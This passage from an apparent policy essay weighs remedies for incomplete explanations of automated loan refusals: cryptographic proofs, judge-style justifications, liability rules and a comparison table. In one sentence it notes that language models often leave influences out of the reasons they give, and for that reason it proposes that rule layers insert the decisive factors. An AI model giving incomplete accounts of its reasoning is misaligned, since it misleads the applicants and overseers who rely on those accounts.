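Cryptography can address that last problem without making the model public. The lender first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters calculated from its model. The string reveals nothing about the model, but it prevents the lender from later claiming that the string came from a different model. With each explanation, the lender sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone check that a calculation was correct without seeing the secret numbers used in it. *ExpProof* (2025) developed such proofs for versions of LIME.

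The proof establishes that

e = A(f, x)

where f is the committed model, x is the applicant's data, A is the method the lender has declared and e is the explanation. The lender therefore can't invent an explanation or compute it from a friendlier model. If it has also fixed its random seeds in advance, it can't keep rerunning the method until the postcode drops out.

The explanation can still be incomplete, because A itself may leave the postcode out. If A is SHAP with only the applicant's neighbours as background data, it correctly gives her postcode a value of zero, and the lender can prove that it did. If A instead searches for counterfactuals but may change only income, credit history and card balances, it advises her to improve the last two, with a mathematical guarantee that the advice came from the declared method. She might well trust this advice more than an ordinary letter, although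 both omit her postcode.

Completeness instead requires that changing any single input e doesn't mention would leave the decision the same. In principle, a lender could prove this by running the committed model inside the proof once for each alternative value of each such input. It could not prove this for the letter about credit history and card balances, because the applicant would not have been refused at another address.

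Such proofs take much more computation than the model itself, and an applicant needs software or a trusted organisation to check them. They also do not show whether her data are correct. If the lender has an old address on file, the proof will be valid even though the model used the wrong postcode.

### Justifying the decision

Górski proposes that lenders justify their decisions, as judges do, instead of describing the model. He compares a bank that uses a credit score to a judge who relies on an expert. The judge can't simply say that the expert decided. According to Górski, Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for automated decisions.

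In the loan applicant's case, this remedy, unlike the others, could raise the question of whether the lender may legally use the postcode. If the lender admitted using it, the lender would have to argue in writing that the Consumer Credit Directive allows this, which would be difficult.

But a justification in Górski's sense doesn't have to match what the model did, so the lender can leave out the decisive factor. The proposal alone prevents none of the omissions. A small amendment requiring the justification to cover every decisive factor would fix this.

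Closing the gap would mainly take staff time. Górski suggests that language models, supported by a layer of logical rules, could draft justifications from the case data and the output of an explanation method. Language models often leave influences out of the reasons they give, so the rules, not the model, would have to insert the decisive factors.

### Liability for what the lender knew

A lender that expects to be penalised for omissions has a reason to look for them. German law already penalises some incomplete notices. The amended § 43 in the Bundesgesetzblatt makes it an offence to inform a borrower incorrectly or incompletely about certain matters, including the categories of data behind a refusal that results from a credit database and the right to have a person review an automated decision. But the section doesn't list the explanation that the borrower can then request, so a lender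 apparently commits no offence under it if that explanation leaves out, for example, her postcode.

Private claims fill part of this gap. The same law adds § 37a to the statute that lets consumer associations seek injunctions, so they can act without waiting for an individual to sue. Article 82 of the GDPR provides for compensation, and was among the provisions at issue in a Bayreuth judgment on credit scoring, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). To get compensation, an applicant would have to show that the omission harmed her. She could show this if the lender had her old postcode on file, because she would have corrected it and got the loan. If the postcode was right, telling her that it was decisive would not have got her the loan, and the harm is much harder to quantify.

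Lenders should be liable for omitting any decisive factor that they knew of or could have found by changing one input and rerunning the file. If they were liable only for omissions they knew about, a lender could avoid liability by never testing its letters, and lenders that ran the tests would be the ones at risk. The standard could protect lenders that run the test and report the results, much as the US statute now protects those that follow the commentary.

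Lenders might respond by listing every decisive factor, and dozens of them would exhaust a reader. *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a survey in which most Germans had never looked up their score and barely understood how it worked. This is a reason to be wary of long explanations, but also a reason not to rely on rights that people must request. Lenders could use the letter to name the few factors with the largest effect and tell the reader where to find the full list.

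### Which remedies belong together

| Remedy | Omissions it prevents | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, published model | Those the recipient can find by arithmetic | Perhaps some accuracy; gaming | Proxies; a threshold set by another company |
| Prescribed test for decisive factors | Those that come from the choice of method, comparison group or columns | Detailed rules for each kind of model | Whether lenders comply |
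| Question about a named factor | Any factor the recipient thinks of | Answering requests; revealing part of the model | Unsuspected factors and combinations |
| Audit with full access | Any that break a rule, in the letters checked | Trained auditors; access to private files | Lawful omissions; later changes to the model |
| Cryptographic proof | Those that depend on a swapped model or an invented result | Heavy computation | Whatever the declared method leaves out |
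| Justification | None, unless it must cover the decisive factors | Staff time | Whether the reasons match the model |
| Liability | Those the lender knew of or should have found | Long, defensive letters | How anyone discovers the omission |

The prescribed test and the audit depend on each other most, because auditors need the test as a firm standard for rejecting a letter, and only an audit would show whether lenders run the test. Liability gives lenders a reason to run it before an audit. A right to ask about a named factor works well alongside these measures, provided the applicant also gets a list of the inputs. This right is probably the easiest place to start, since the lender only has to rerun one file.

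Cryptographic proofs and readable models are closer to alternatives than to complements. A lender that publishes its formula has little need for such proofs, while one that insists on secrecy could commit to its model and prove the result of the prescribed test without revealing the model. Justification should come after the other measures, because a lender asked to justify its decision first can choose to defend something easier than the postcode. Once it has had to name the postcode, asking it to defend that factor is worthwhile.
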